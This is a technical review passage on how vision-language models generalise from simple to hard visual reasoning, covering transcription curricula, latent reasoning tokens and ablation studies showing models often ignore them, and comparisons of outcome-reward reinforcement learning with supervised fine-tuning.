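Robot tasks rarely need long chains of dependent steps. Park, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) tested such chains in *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning*, using puzzles that a program can present as an image or as equivalent text. In the easiest puzzle, the model reads consecutive numbers from a table, given as a picture or as LaTeX code (a text format for documents). Simple examples of this puzzle have 5 to 10 numbers, and hard ones have 25 to 30.

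The researchers trained a VLM with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as its language model on 80,000 simple examples with written reasoning. It solved 80% of the hard examples when both training and testing used text, but only 20% when both used images. The model was much less able to extend the procedure to longer sequences when it had to read the table from an image.

Park and colleagues then taught the model to transcribe the picture into LaTeX before reasoning. This helped a great deal on hard images but tripled the length of the output. A training method they call Mix avoids most of that cost by combining three kinds of example in equal numbers:

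- text, then reasoning, then the answer
- an image, then reasoning, then the answer
- an image, then its transcription, then reasoning, then the answer

A model trained this way starts reasoning without first transcribing the image, and it still keeps most of the improvement. For sequences of 15 to 20 numbers, it came close to the accuracy that text training reaches on text inputs. A gap remained for sequences of 25 to 30 numbers, but a short period of text-only training beforehand closed it.

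Park and colleagues describe only the conversion from image to text as internalised, and the model still writes the rest of its reasoning. The model no longer copies out the whole table first, but it still writes the row, column and value of each cell it reads. When the researchers tried shorter reasoning that listed only the numbers, training on images worked poorly.

The size of the original gap also depends on details of the test. With training on images alone, accuracy on 15 to 20 numbers ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the colour that marked the cells. The 80% and 20% are scores for the numbers in the written reasoning, because the final answers didn't generalise to longer sequences in the same way.

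### When skipping the transcription costs accuracy

Three other tasks are harder. Table Readout follows a winding path through a table, Grid Navigation requires a route that collects objects and avoids obstacles, and Visual Analogy asks which of four images completes a pattern. Training on simple examples never brought accuracy on hard ones above 25%, even with text. Park and colleagues therefore added hard examples in text form, but never hard images, and called this Mix+. Align-Mix+ puts a short stage before it, with 10,000 simple examples that are either text or images with a transcription. After 120,000 examples in the main stage, accuracy on hard images was as follows, in per cent:

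| | Table Readout | Grid Navigation | Visual Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mix+** | 64 | 92 | 35 |
| **Align-Mix+** | 76 | 96 | 56 |

On Table Readout and Visual Analogy, Mix+ was 20 to 30 points behind a model that always transcribed the image first. The skill of transcribing was still there, and the researchers could bring it back by starting the model's response with the word "Convert". These are the accuracies of the same models with and without that prompt:

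| Task and training | No transcription (%) | Transcription (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Table Readout, Mix+** | 73.2 | 96.6 |
| **Table Readout, Align-Mix+** | 87.6 | 98.0 |
| **Visual Analogy, Mix+** | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| **Visual Analogy, text-only training, then Align-Mix+** | 73.6 | 70.2 |

(The Table Readout models had twice as much training data as those in the previous table.)

Writing out the transcription made a difference of 23 points on Table Readout and 16 on Visual Analogy, which suggests that Mix+ had not fully internalised it. The extra early training more than halved the difference on Table Readout and, together with text-only training, removed the one on Visual Analogy.

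Park and colleagues ran a good control for the early stage. They replaced its transcription examples with plain image examples, keeping the number of examples and the main stage the same. Accuracy on hard images fell from 76% to 52% on Table Readout and from 66% to 19% on Visual Analogy. Each score comes from only 100 test examples, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Briefly training a model to write intermediate text can evidently have a lasting effect, even when the model later skips that text. However, unlike the STCR label stage, the main stage still included some transcriptions, so training on them never stopped.

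Results were less consistent with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model the STCR study used. With 60,000 examples, Align-Mix+ beat Mix+ on hard images by 92% to 66% in Table Readout and by 34% to 17% in Visual Analogy, but in Grid Navigation it scored lower, 58% to 85%. An early stage that helps one task can apparently hinder another, even with the same starting model.

The transcriptions also show that an answer can depend only loosely on written steps. On Visual Analogy, the Mix+ model's transcriptions were right only 47% of the time, but it still solved 44% of the puzzles it transcribed wrongly. The overall score implies that it solved about 60% of those it transcribed correctly. The text clearly helped, but the model could also answer correctly when the text contained errors, either because the important details were right or because it went back to the image. The STCR model could likewise answer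 correctly despite errors in its descriptions.

### Does the model transcribe silently?

Park and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training gradients, which are the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters. Let g_simple be the average gradient on simple images and g_hard the average on hard ones. Their alignment score is

⟨g_simple, g_hard⟩ / ⟨g_hard, g_hard⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Park and colleagues prove that, for very small steps of ordinary gradient descent, the score equals the improvement on hard images from training on a simple image, divided by the improvement from training on a hard one. A score of 0.3 means that simple images teach the model 30% as much about hard images as hard images themselves would.

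Mix scored higher than training without transcriptions, especially when gradients were large and the model was learning fastest. Align-Mix+ scored higher than Mix+ early in training for the same reason. Writing transcriptions seems to put the network in a state where what it learns from short tables also applies to long ones.

This explains how the training helps, but not what the model computes afterwards. A network could produce the same gradients by building an internal copy of the table without writing it out, or by getting better at finding the right cells. The researchers also traced which pixels most influenced each written step. With Align-Mix+, these pixels lay closer to the highlighted path and its row and column names than with Mix+, which suggests better visual features. Nobody tested whether a hidden transcription existed or whether altering it would change the answer. The Mix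 results are good evidence that the benefit of one written step can survive its removal, but retained visual features explain them at least as well as an internalised transcription does.

### Removing the rest of the reasoning

The transcription is only the first step of the solution. Park and colleagues also tried removing the reasoning that follows it, which is closer to what the STCR label stage does. They report the results for Visual Analogy and say the two table-reading tasks gave similar results.

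When they dropped the reasoning from the main stage all at once, accuracy on hard images was 0.6% with Mix+. Starting with a stage that included full reasoning barely helped, and the best result was 3.6%. Removing the reasoning gradually, with a version of Deng and colleagues' method, gave at most 3.4%. (These scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because the model also has to name the pattern in each example and option.)

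Park and colleagues may have removed the reasoning steps too quickly. They removed them over 40% of the 120,000 examples, which is only about 375 updates at 128 examples per update. Deng and colleagues' models also failed when the steps were removed too quickly. Park and colleagues call their attempts preliminary and don't rule out that a more careful schedule would work.

Speed can't be the whole explanation, because an even faster schedule worked on text. After training on 10,000 examples, a third of them hard text puzzles, the model solved 97.8% of hard text puzzles without writing its reasoning. This ability didn't carry over to images. When the researchers then trained the model on the usual mixture of text and images, again without reasoning, it solved none of the hard image puzzles.

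In the simple puzzles, both examples and the question vary in the same attribute, such as colour, while in the hard ones each varies in a different attribute. The errors show that, without written reasoning, the models treated the hard images exactly as if they were simple ones. They had learnt a rule that was always right for the training images, so the label loss did not favour a more general one. For the full chain of reasoning, Park and colleagues' results therefore support the third outcome, in which the model relearns the task from labels and relies on a shortcut.

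## Do vision-language models use latent tokens that replace written steps?

Some developers have the model produce latent tokens, which are continuous vectors, where its written reasoning would otherwise go. A vector can represent visual details, such as the shape of a crumpled sleeve, better than a sentence can. But most of the VLMs tested give much the same answers when researchers replace the vectors with noise.

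The training resembles the STCR curriculum in using supervised steps first and bare answers afterwards. It is easier to investigate because latent tokens are at known positions, so researchers can overwrite them and see whether the answer changes.

### From helper images to latent tokens

The training data for these methods usually include helper images, such as a crop of the relevant part of a photograph. To reason, the model emits a start marker, then repeatedly feeds its last hidden state back in as input instead of turning it into a word. It produces a fixed number of these vectors, typically 6 to 12, before an end marker returns it to ordinary text.

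Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, write the loss that such methods share as

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(y_t | y_{<t}, z, x) + γ · (1/K) Σ ℓ(ẑ_k, z*_k)

The first term is the usual loss on the T text tokens y_t, given the input x and the latents z. The second pulls each of the model's K latents, ẑ_k, towards a target vector z*_k, which usually comes from running a helper image through a vision encoder. ℓ measures the distance between them, and γ sets its weight. Developers later drop the second term and train only on the text, often with outcome rewards.

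In *Mull-Tokens*, Ray, Abdelkader and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in stages. The model reads the same placeholder token at every latent position, so any reasoning has to happen in the hidden states it computes there.

In the first stage, a placeholder precedes each piece of a reasoning trace made of words and pictures. Its hidden state h_t has to predict the piece that follows. For a word c_t, the loss is the usual −log p(c_t | s_{<t}), where s_{<t} is everything before it. For a picture, it is 1 − cos(h_t, v_t), where v_t is the average of the encoder's vectors for that picture. The full loss is

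L₁ = L_AR + λ_text Σ −log p(c_t | s_{<t}) + λ_img Σ (1 − cos(h_t, v_t))

where L_AR covers the question and answer. In the second stage the trace disappears, leaving the question q, 20 placeholders and the answer, and training minimises

L₂ = −Σ log p(y_ℓ | q, z₁, …, z₂₀, y_{<ℓ})

A third stage rewards correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of spatial reasoning:

| Training | Average (%) |
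|---|---|
| **Answers only, no placeholders** | 50.9 |
| **Written reasoning, then answers** | 48.9 |
| **Placeholders, second stage only** | 48.5 |
| **Placeholders, first stage with text traces only** | 51.9 |
| **Placeholders, first stage with text and pictures** | 53.9 |
| **The same, plus outcome rewards** | 54.0 |

Without the first stage, placeholders lowered accuracy, much as empty thinking tokens did in robot policies. Adding the first stage raised accuracy by 5.4 points, even though the model then trained on answers alone. This is better evidence than the STCR study's for training on reasoning first and answers afterwards, because the comparison model has the same output format. However, as in that study, the first stage also gave the model extra training on sequences that end in answers.

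The gain doesn't show that the model uses its placeholders. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that after the second stage, the model could still answer directly from the image and question. They expect outcome rewards to discourage this, but a right answer gets the same reward whether or not the model used the placeholders, and here the rewards added only 0.1 points.

### Replacing the latents

Viveiros and colleagues tested published models from four methods: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. They ran each model as usual but replaced its latents with zeros, random noise or latents from an unrelated image, none of which contains information about the right answer. In a fourth test, they skipped the latents by inserting the end marker straight after the start marker.

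The next table shows percentage accuracy on V*, a set of 191 questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. SFT marks a model after supervised fine-tuning, and RL marks the same model after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Own latents | Unrelated image | Zeros | Noise | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ILVR** | 63 | 61 | 65 | 60 | 46 |
| **LVR** | 80 | 81 | 80 | 81 | 81 |
| **LanteRn SFT** | 63 | 63 | 60 | 64 | 62 |
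| **LanteRn RL** | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 71 |
| **Monet SFT** | 75 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 78 |
| **Monet RL** | 82 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 78 |

For every model, at least one replacement for the latent tokens leaves accuracy within 2 points, both here and on BLINK, a test of visual perception. A model that needed the information in its latents would lose accuracy whenever that information was missing, so one harmless replacement is enough to show that it doesn't need it. ILVR's accuracy drops 17 points when it skips its latents, but probably because skipping them breaks the expected format. Replacing them with zeros removes just as much information and doesn't lower its accuracy.

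Picking the least harmful of four replacements slightly favours this conclusion, and 191 questions are too few to rule out a small effect. Viveiros and colleagues therefore also used 3,000 questions from VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the methods. Again, each model had at least one replacement that its own latents did not significantly beat. Even the target vectors only raised LVR's score from 73% to 77%, and it scored 78% with no latents.

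Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, used mediation analysis to test whether the input affects the latent tokens and whether those tokens affect the answer. They found little effect at either step. When they changed the whole input, the latents at a given position stayed very similar, even across different kinds of task. When they set every latent in Monet to the same fixed vector, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

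They also wrote 30 new multiple-choice questions about the image regions that Monet's latents were supposed to represent. Monet got 76.67% right when given the image, but when given only the latents it did worse than a model guessing from the question text. This failure is weaker evidence than the replacements because Monet had never learnt to answer from latents alone. A failed probe of a text model is weaker evidence for much the same reason.

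Two other studies had similar results. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), corrupting the latents changed accuracy on V* by at most about 4 points in any variant. *Ablate-to-Validate* (Zhang, Bigverdi and Krishna, 2026) found that VLMs kept most of their improvement when the contents of their latents were corrupted or replaced.

Written steps are harder to replace. Li and colleagues trained a VLM to describe in words what the helper images would have shown. When they had another model rewrite the VLM's descriptions to support a wrong answer, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%. This isn't a fair comparison with the fixed vector, though, because the vector, unlike the rewritten text, didn't support any particular answer.

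Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, ran a fairer test. They took four models that produce both text and latent tokens, and disrupted each kind of step in the same ways, by deleting it, swapping in material from another example, or shuffling its order. They then measured the probability the model gave to its original answer. In most cases, disrupting the text lowered that probability more, so models that produce both seem to do most of their reasoning in words.

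### Where the accuracy gains come from

These methods often improve accuracy, so something other than the contents of the latents must help. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, tested the latents' start and end markers separately from their contents. They collected the questions that a model answered correctly with latents and wrongly without them, then kept the markers and removed everything in between. In most versions of ILVR and of their own method, MVH, the model still solved 78% to 100% of those questions. Changing the contents while keeping the markers moved average accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

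Disabling the markers was far more harmful in some models. Accuracy fell by 59 points in one version of MVH and by 65 in one version of ILVR, because the models kept starting new blocks of latents and never reached an answer. The models had apparently learnt to use the markers as a signal to enter and leave a particular way of processing the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because disabling the markers made almost no difference in Monet and a later version of ILVR.

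MVH and ILVR also attend to a narrower part of the image while producing latents than while answering. When Guo and colleagues transplanted this pattern of attention, it was not reliably better than an equally narrow focus on a random part of the image, so the narrowing is not good evidence that the latents help the model find the relevant part.

Some of the gain may come from training on more relevant data. Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn with meaningless placeholders in place of the latents. This version reached 79% on held-out questions, the same as one that received the target vectors during both training and testing.

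### Why models bypass their latents

The loss does little to make a model use its latents. As Luo and colleagues point out, the text loss is the same whether a model relies on its latents or answers just as well without them. The loss in the STCR label stage has the same limitation for intermediate steps. The alignment loss measures how closely the latents resemble their targets, not whether the answer depends on them.

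Luo and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of mutual information between the latents and the answer, given the image, question and earlier text. This is a poor measure of whether the model uses the latents. A latent that the model computes from those inputs can't add information to them, even if the answer depends on it completely. But it can hold a result that later layers would otherwise have to compute.

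A crop of the original photograph saves very little work, and Viveiros and colleagues think this is the main reason that models bypass their latents. To test it, they masked the relevant part of each input image but still computed the target latents from the unmasked crop. Each column below shows a separately trained version of LanteRn, except in the last row, where the models had placeholders throughout training:

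| Latents supplied | Original images (%) | Masked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets from the right crop** | 79 | 75 |
| **Targets from an unrelated image** | 78 | 61 |
| **Noise** | 79 | 59 |
| **Zeros** | 80 | 59 |
| **Placeholders throughout training** | 79 | 59 |

The contents of the latent tokens made no difference with the original images but added about 15 points when the images were masked. The architecture and training method hadn't changed, so LanteRn could use latents all along but didn't need to with the original images. The masked test is artificial, however, because the latents contain information that the input lacks, which can't happen when a model generates its own latents.

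Viveiros and colleagues therefore designed a puzzle in which the input contains everything needed but the answer takes work to find. The model sees a shape like a Tetris piece and a rotated copy of it. It has to apply the same rotation to another shape and pick the result from four options. The helper image shows the rotation being carried out. After training on 4,000 examples, LanteRn scored as follows on 400 new ones:

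| Latents supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| **Targets** | 86 |
| **The model's own** | 33 |
| **Targets from a random other puzzle** | 30 |
| **Noise** | 26 |
| **Zeros** | 25 |
| **Placeholders throughout training** | 34 |

The gap between 86% and the 25% expected from guessing confirms that the model relies on its latents when they supply a hard part of the solution, but it doesn't show that the model can rotate shapes. Judging by the example that Viveiros and colleagues print, the helper image is a colourless picture of the rotated shape, which is the correct option. With the targets supplied, the model mostly has to find the matching option.

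### Why the model's own latents contain so little

The model's own latents raised accuracy only to 33%, no better than placeholders did. The model had learnt to use helpful latents but not to produce them.

Viveiros and colleagues attribute this to collapse, meaning that a model produces nearly the same latents for every input. The average cosine similarity between LanteRn's latents for different examples was 0.98 on both the Tetris puzzles and VisCoT, although the VisCoT targets had a similarity of only 0.60. The gap between latents and targets was larger for LVR (0.85 against 0.22) and ILVR (0.82 against 0.33). Monet was an exception because its targets were already very similar to one another.

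They also checked whether a model's latents resembled the right targets. For each of 300 examples, they ranked all 300 targets by similarity to the model's latents. The correct target ranked in the top ten at most 10% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance.

Part of the problem is that errors build up as the model feeds each latent back in. When Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR the first six target vectors, its seventh latent had a similarity of 0.478 to the correct target, compared with 0.430 when it generated the first six itself. But even its first latent, which had no earlier errors to build on, reached only 0.484. The alignment loss may contribute too. If a model can't determine how the rotated shape looks, it minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the possible targets, and these averages look much alike.

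Avoiding collapse doesn't necessarily make a model use its latents. Guo and colleagues designed MVH so that its latents would vary with the input, and their average similarity was only 0.68. Replacing them still had little effect. When the researchers blanked the image and supplied latents that MVH had produced with the image in view, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% with the image itself. (Few examples were suitable for this test, so the figures are imprecise.)

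### Attempts to make latents matter

*UniVLR* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence from an ordinary latent model. Models with both text and latents rely on the text, so *UniVLR* removes the text. It renders each piece of written reasoning as an image, places it next to the helper image, and trains the latents to match the encoder's vectors for the combined image. At inference, the model produces 12 latents and then its answer.

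Setting these latents to zero lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% on questions that compare several objects in very large images. Repeating the first latent in every position lowered it from 78.8% to 73.0% on questions about single objects. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the latents carry information relevant to the task. But each set has only 100 samples, so a drop of 5.6 points is about six samples. Zeros can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to lost information. For example, Monet SFT scored 76% on VisCoT with its latents, 41% with zeros in their place, and 78% with no latents.

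Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, repeated the test on UniVLR with three other replacements: latents from a blank image, latents from an example with a different answer, and noise scaled to the same size. Accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points. These results don't strictly contradict the earlier ones, but latents from an example with a different answer should lower accuracy the most if the contents of latents guide the model. UniVLR probably depends very little on its latents.

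Luo and colleagues instead changed the loss so that ignoring the latents has a cost. During training, their AnchorSim method makes each prediction twice, once with the latents visible and once with them hidden, and minimises

L = L_distill − λ · JSD(p_visible, p_hidden)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. L_distill keeps the predictions sensible by training the model to match a slowly updated copy of itself that is given the correct answer.

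Before this training, disrupting the latent tokens changed 15% to 17% of the model's answers and didn't lower its accuracy. Afterwards, it changed 29% to 37% and lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. The new loss directly rewards this sensitivity, so the change isn't evidence of better reasoning. The rise in average accuracy on nine benchmarks, from 59.7% to 62.4%, is more persuasive, although more training and a teacher that had access to the answers may also have contributed.

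CVRR, a method by Park, Jung and Kang, takes the hidden states at the question's positions about three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when they already contain a lot of information from the image. It passes these states through the same layer several times, with the image still available. It then deletes everything else derived from the image, so the remaining layers have to answer from the updated question states.

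CVRR scored 81.2% on V*, but only 14.0% when the researchers replaced its final state with one from another example. They ran a more careful test on pairs of similar photographs with the same question but different answers. Swapping the states within a pair lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%, so the state must carry information about the picture as well as the question. Older latent methods retrained under the restriction scored no higher than 39.8% on V*.

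The forced route made the latents necessary but barely improved accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with the image available throughout, scored 80.6% on V*, about one question fewer than CVRR. On the paired photographs, it got both answers right for 52.0% of pairs, compared with 52.7% for CVRR. Without the repeated passes, CVRR scored 22.7% on the pairs, so the passes seem mainly to recover accuracy lost to the restriction. They may still involve some step-by-step work, since Park, Jung and Kang found that different parts of the image mattered from one pass to the next.

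### The same loophole in training on bare labels

The label stage of the STCR curriculum constrains a model even less than these methods, since it has no reserved positions for reasoning and no intermediate targets. The latent experiments suggest that a model tends to use an intermediate step only if the answer is hard to reach without it. LanteRn did not use crops of a photograph that was already in its input, but it relied on a rotated shape that it couldn't work out itself. The text model with readable column totals fits this pattern, because a copy trained only on answers never learnt to multiply.

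For most pairs, judging progress is probably closer to the crops. Even the STCR group's baseline that scored each photograph separately was right about 70% of the time. If the position of the arm or the general look of the shirt is usually enough to get the answer, training on labels puts little pressure on the model to keep comparing hems and sleeves. There is more pressure on pairs where those cues fail, but the labels are useful there only if the model can make the comparison. On the Tetris puzzles, LanteRn needed the rotated shape but couldn't produce it.

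A model that bypasses its latent tokens may still reason internally elsewhere. Park, Jung and Kang found that in untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hidden states at the question's positions were enough for 75.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% when the later layers could also use the image positions. Before those layers, the model had already moved nearly everything it needed from the image into ordinary hidden states. The STCR model has no latent tokens, so if it still compares hems after its label stage, it would have to do so in hidden states like these.

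## Is it better to keep the reasoning written and reward only the answer?

Outcome-reward training can use the same easy-to-produce labels as the label stage of the STCR curriculum, but keep the written steps that stage drops. A model first learns from examples with written reasoning, as before. It then writes its own reasoning for each new question, and a program checks only the final answer. In the shirt example, the right answer would come from the order of the frames, so nobody would have to write or check a description.

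Keeping the reasoning written and rewarding only the answer means the model doesn't have to internalise the steps, but it has to write them every time it answers. On visual tasks, the extra writing often doesn't improve accuracy, and the written steps aren't always the ones that led to the answer.

### How a reward for the answer trains the steps

Much of the recent work uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. Suppose a VLM writes four responses to the shirt question, and the right answer is image 2:

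| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The hem is nearer the collar in image 2 | Image 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
| **B** | The arm has drawn back in image 2 | Image 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
| **C** | Mistakes a shadow for the hem | Image 1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| **D** | The hem is nearer the collar in image 1 | Image 2 | 1 | +0.58 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean (0.75), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.43). Training then maximises an objective that Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, write as

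J = (1/G) Σ_k (1/|y_k|) Σ_t min(ρ_{k,t} A_k, clip(ρ_{k,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_k)

G is the number of responses, |y_k| is the length of response k in tokens, and A_k is its advantage. The ratio ρ_{k,t} is the new probability of token t divided by its probability when the model generated the response. J rises when the tokens of response A become more likely or those of response C become less likely. The clip limits each update. If ε is 0.2 and a token in response A started at a probability of 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 does not increase J further. Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

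Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so rewarding the answer also trains the written reasoning, such as the sentence about the hem. This makes the model more likely to reach the right answer through written reasoning, which the label stage does not train.

However, the reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning. Response B uses the arm's posture as a shortcut and response D contradicts itself, yet both receive the same reward as response A. With only two images to choose from, bad reasoning will often reach the right answer by luck. The effect of luck averages out over many questions, but a shortcut that works throughout training keeps getting rewarded.

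If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that is right 90% of the time gives a mix of right and wrong responses on about 34% of questions, and one that is right 99% of the time does so on about 4%. With GRPO, the model therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty, but the developer still pays to generate responses to the rest.

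### Preparing a model for the reward

Like the first STCR stage, the usual fine-tuning on written reasoning gives the answer very little weight. In Vision-R1, a dataset of visual questions with reasoning, the reasoning is on average 150 times as long as the answer, so the answer gets less than 1% of the loss's weight. Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Thinking*, propose a loss called SCALe that averages over the two parts separately:

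L = w(τ) · L_think + L_answer,  w(τ) = 0.5 + 0.25 (1 + cos(πτ/T))

Over T training steps, w falls smoothly from 1 to 0.5, so the answer's share of the weight rises from one half to two thirds. Unlike the STCR recipe, SCALe never reduces the weight on the reasoning to zero, and the model keeps writing its steps.

Perek and colleagues tested SCALe on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and IconQA, which asks about diagrams. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

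| Model and test | Ordinary fine-tuning | SCALe | Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | SCALe, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaVA 7B, ScienceQA** | 80.2 | 82.6 | 80.9 | 83.4 |
| **LLaVA 7B, IconQA** | 67.5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
| **Gemma 4B, ScienceQA** | 85.8 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| **Gemma 4B, IconQA** | 64.8 | 65.8 | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| **Qwen 3B, ScienceQA** | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.1 | 85.8 |
| **Qwen 3B, IconQA** | 71.4 | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

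SCALe's reported gains of up to 3% after fine-tuning and 5% after GRPO are relative. In absolute terms, the largest gains are 2.4 and 3.5 percentage points, and the average gains are 0.9 and 1.7 points. Some of the individual gains could be due to chance, since a score on the 2,017 ScienceQA questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

Much of SCALe's accuracy gain after fine-tuning may come from finishing more responses. Models sometimes kept reasoning without giving an answer, and SCALe reduced the rate of these failures by an average of 1.1 points, slightly more than the gain in accuracy. The weight schedule seems to matter little at this stage, since a version with fixed weights scored within 0.4 points of the full method on Qwen. After GRPO, however, the fixed-weight version was about 1.5 points behind.

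Adding GRPO after ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by only about 0.6 points on average and slightly lowered both of Gemma's. SCALe without GRPO did about as well in roughly a seventh of the training time, so a better-balanced loss seems to provide at least part of the reward's benefit.

Another way to prepare a model is to begin with easier questions. In *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models* (2025), Deng, Zou and colleagues found that small VLMs trained with reinforcement learning improved quickly on simple tasks, then became unstable on complex ones and got worse at tasks they had already mastered. Their method, Curr-ReFT, orders training by the form of the answer, starting with yes-or-no questions, then multiple choice, then open questions such as locating an object. In the multiple-choice stage, an incomplete set of correct options receives a reward of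 0.2.

In the yes-or-no stage, the prompt tells the model to reply with only "yes" or "no". The model therefore starts with bare answers and moves to tasks that call for reasoning later, roughly the reverse of the STCR order. Deng, Zou and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way matches models with 32 billion parameters. The training also includes fine-tuning on 1,520 responses that GPT-4o had rated highly, so this result doesn't measure the effect of the ordering alone.

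### Should perception have its own stage?

Longer reasoning helps little if the model has misread the image. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the errors that Qwen3-VL-8B made on three visual-maths datasets. Claude attributed 86.9% of the wrong answers to perception. The exact figure depends on Claude's judgement, but *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness by splitting problems into smaller questions. Models scored about 20% lower on questions that required reasoning about the image than on those that required only text.

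Wu and colleagues therefore use GRPO in three stages: perception, reasoning about text, and reasoning about images. For the perception stage, they generate questions from detailed captions and keep only those that the model answers correctly from the caption but wrongly from the image. This filter is useful because the model can evidently handle the remaining questions and fails only at perception.

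Training in stages gave 1.5% higher maths accuracy than mixing all the data, and the reasoning was 20.8% shorter. Reversing the order of the stages lowered Qwen2.5-VL's average on visual maths from 42.3% to 37.7%. Training on reasoning alone improved visual maths but lowered the score on one general visual test by 1.6%.

This supports part of the STCR design, whose reasoning stage mostly teaches the model to describe what it sees. It also casts doubt on the method, because Wu and colleagues got better results from rewarding correct answers about an image than from fine-tuning on captions (by 8.2% on one visual-maths test). A model trained to imitate descriptions can lower its loss by learning their usual patterns, whereas a model rewarded for answering questions selected because the relevant detail is hard to see has to get that detail right.

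### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than fine-tuning?

The best-known case for rewards is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), which compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). They briefly fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, then gave it either more SFT or RL with an outcome reward, using the same amount of computation. For RL, they used PPO, an older relative of GRPO.

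One task was a card game in which the model has to make 24 from four cards. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other was street navigation, where training used compass directions and the test used left and right. Chu and colleagues also tested each task with unfamiliar images. These are the results for the versions with images, in per cent:

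| Change in the test | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cards, new rule** | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| **Navigation, new directions** | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| **Cards, new suit colour** | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| **Navigation, new cities** | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Fine-tuning made the model worse in every case, and reinforcement learning made it better. Part of the benefit came from repeated attempts, since a checking program flagged the model's errors and let it try again. In the text version of the card game, training with ten rounds of checking improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points for a single round.

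The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much fine-tuning came before it. Without fine-tuning, the model rambled and never learnt the card game. After too much fine-tuning, rewards couldn't restore its performance under new rules. If the STCR label stage had taught a model a firm shortcut, adding rewards afterwards might not remove it.

Later studies attribute much of the difference to the data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied text models on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They suspected that fine-tuned models ignored the instructions because these had never changed in training. To check, they gave a Qwen model new names for the moves but scored its answers by the old names. It succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but kept using the old names.

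They then varied the instructions during training, added written reasoning, or did both. The table gives Qwen's success rates in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, larger numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers only** | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| **Answers only, varied instructions** | 84 | 9 | 3 |
| **Written reasoning** | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| **Written reasoning, varied instructions** | 100 | 40 | 84 |
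| **Reinforcement learning** | 55 | 10 | 69 |

Varying the instructions, much like showing each pair of photographs in both orders, removes one shortcut very effectively but doesn't help the model with harder problems. Written reasoning does help with those, though the models in these rows still wrote their steps in the test. The result therefore supports keeping the written steps but provides little evidence about a model that stops writing them.

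Lin, Sang and colleagues took their reasoning examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so their result also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was unnecessary. The same is true of *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). In that paper, Hou, Zhang and colleagues trained text models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. They noticed that reinforcement learning usually trains on eight responses per question, while fine-tuning uses one. When fine-tuning used about 138,000 responses, the same total as reinforcement learning, it generalised just as well. It did better still when 10% of the responses came from a different, stronger model, but the other 90% came from the model trained with reinforcement learning.

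*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that earlier comparisons differed in optimisation, data and the starting model's ability, and that some used no long written reasoning. The claim in Chu and colleagues' title is therefore too broad, although fine-tuning on a narrow set of bare answers still seems fragile.

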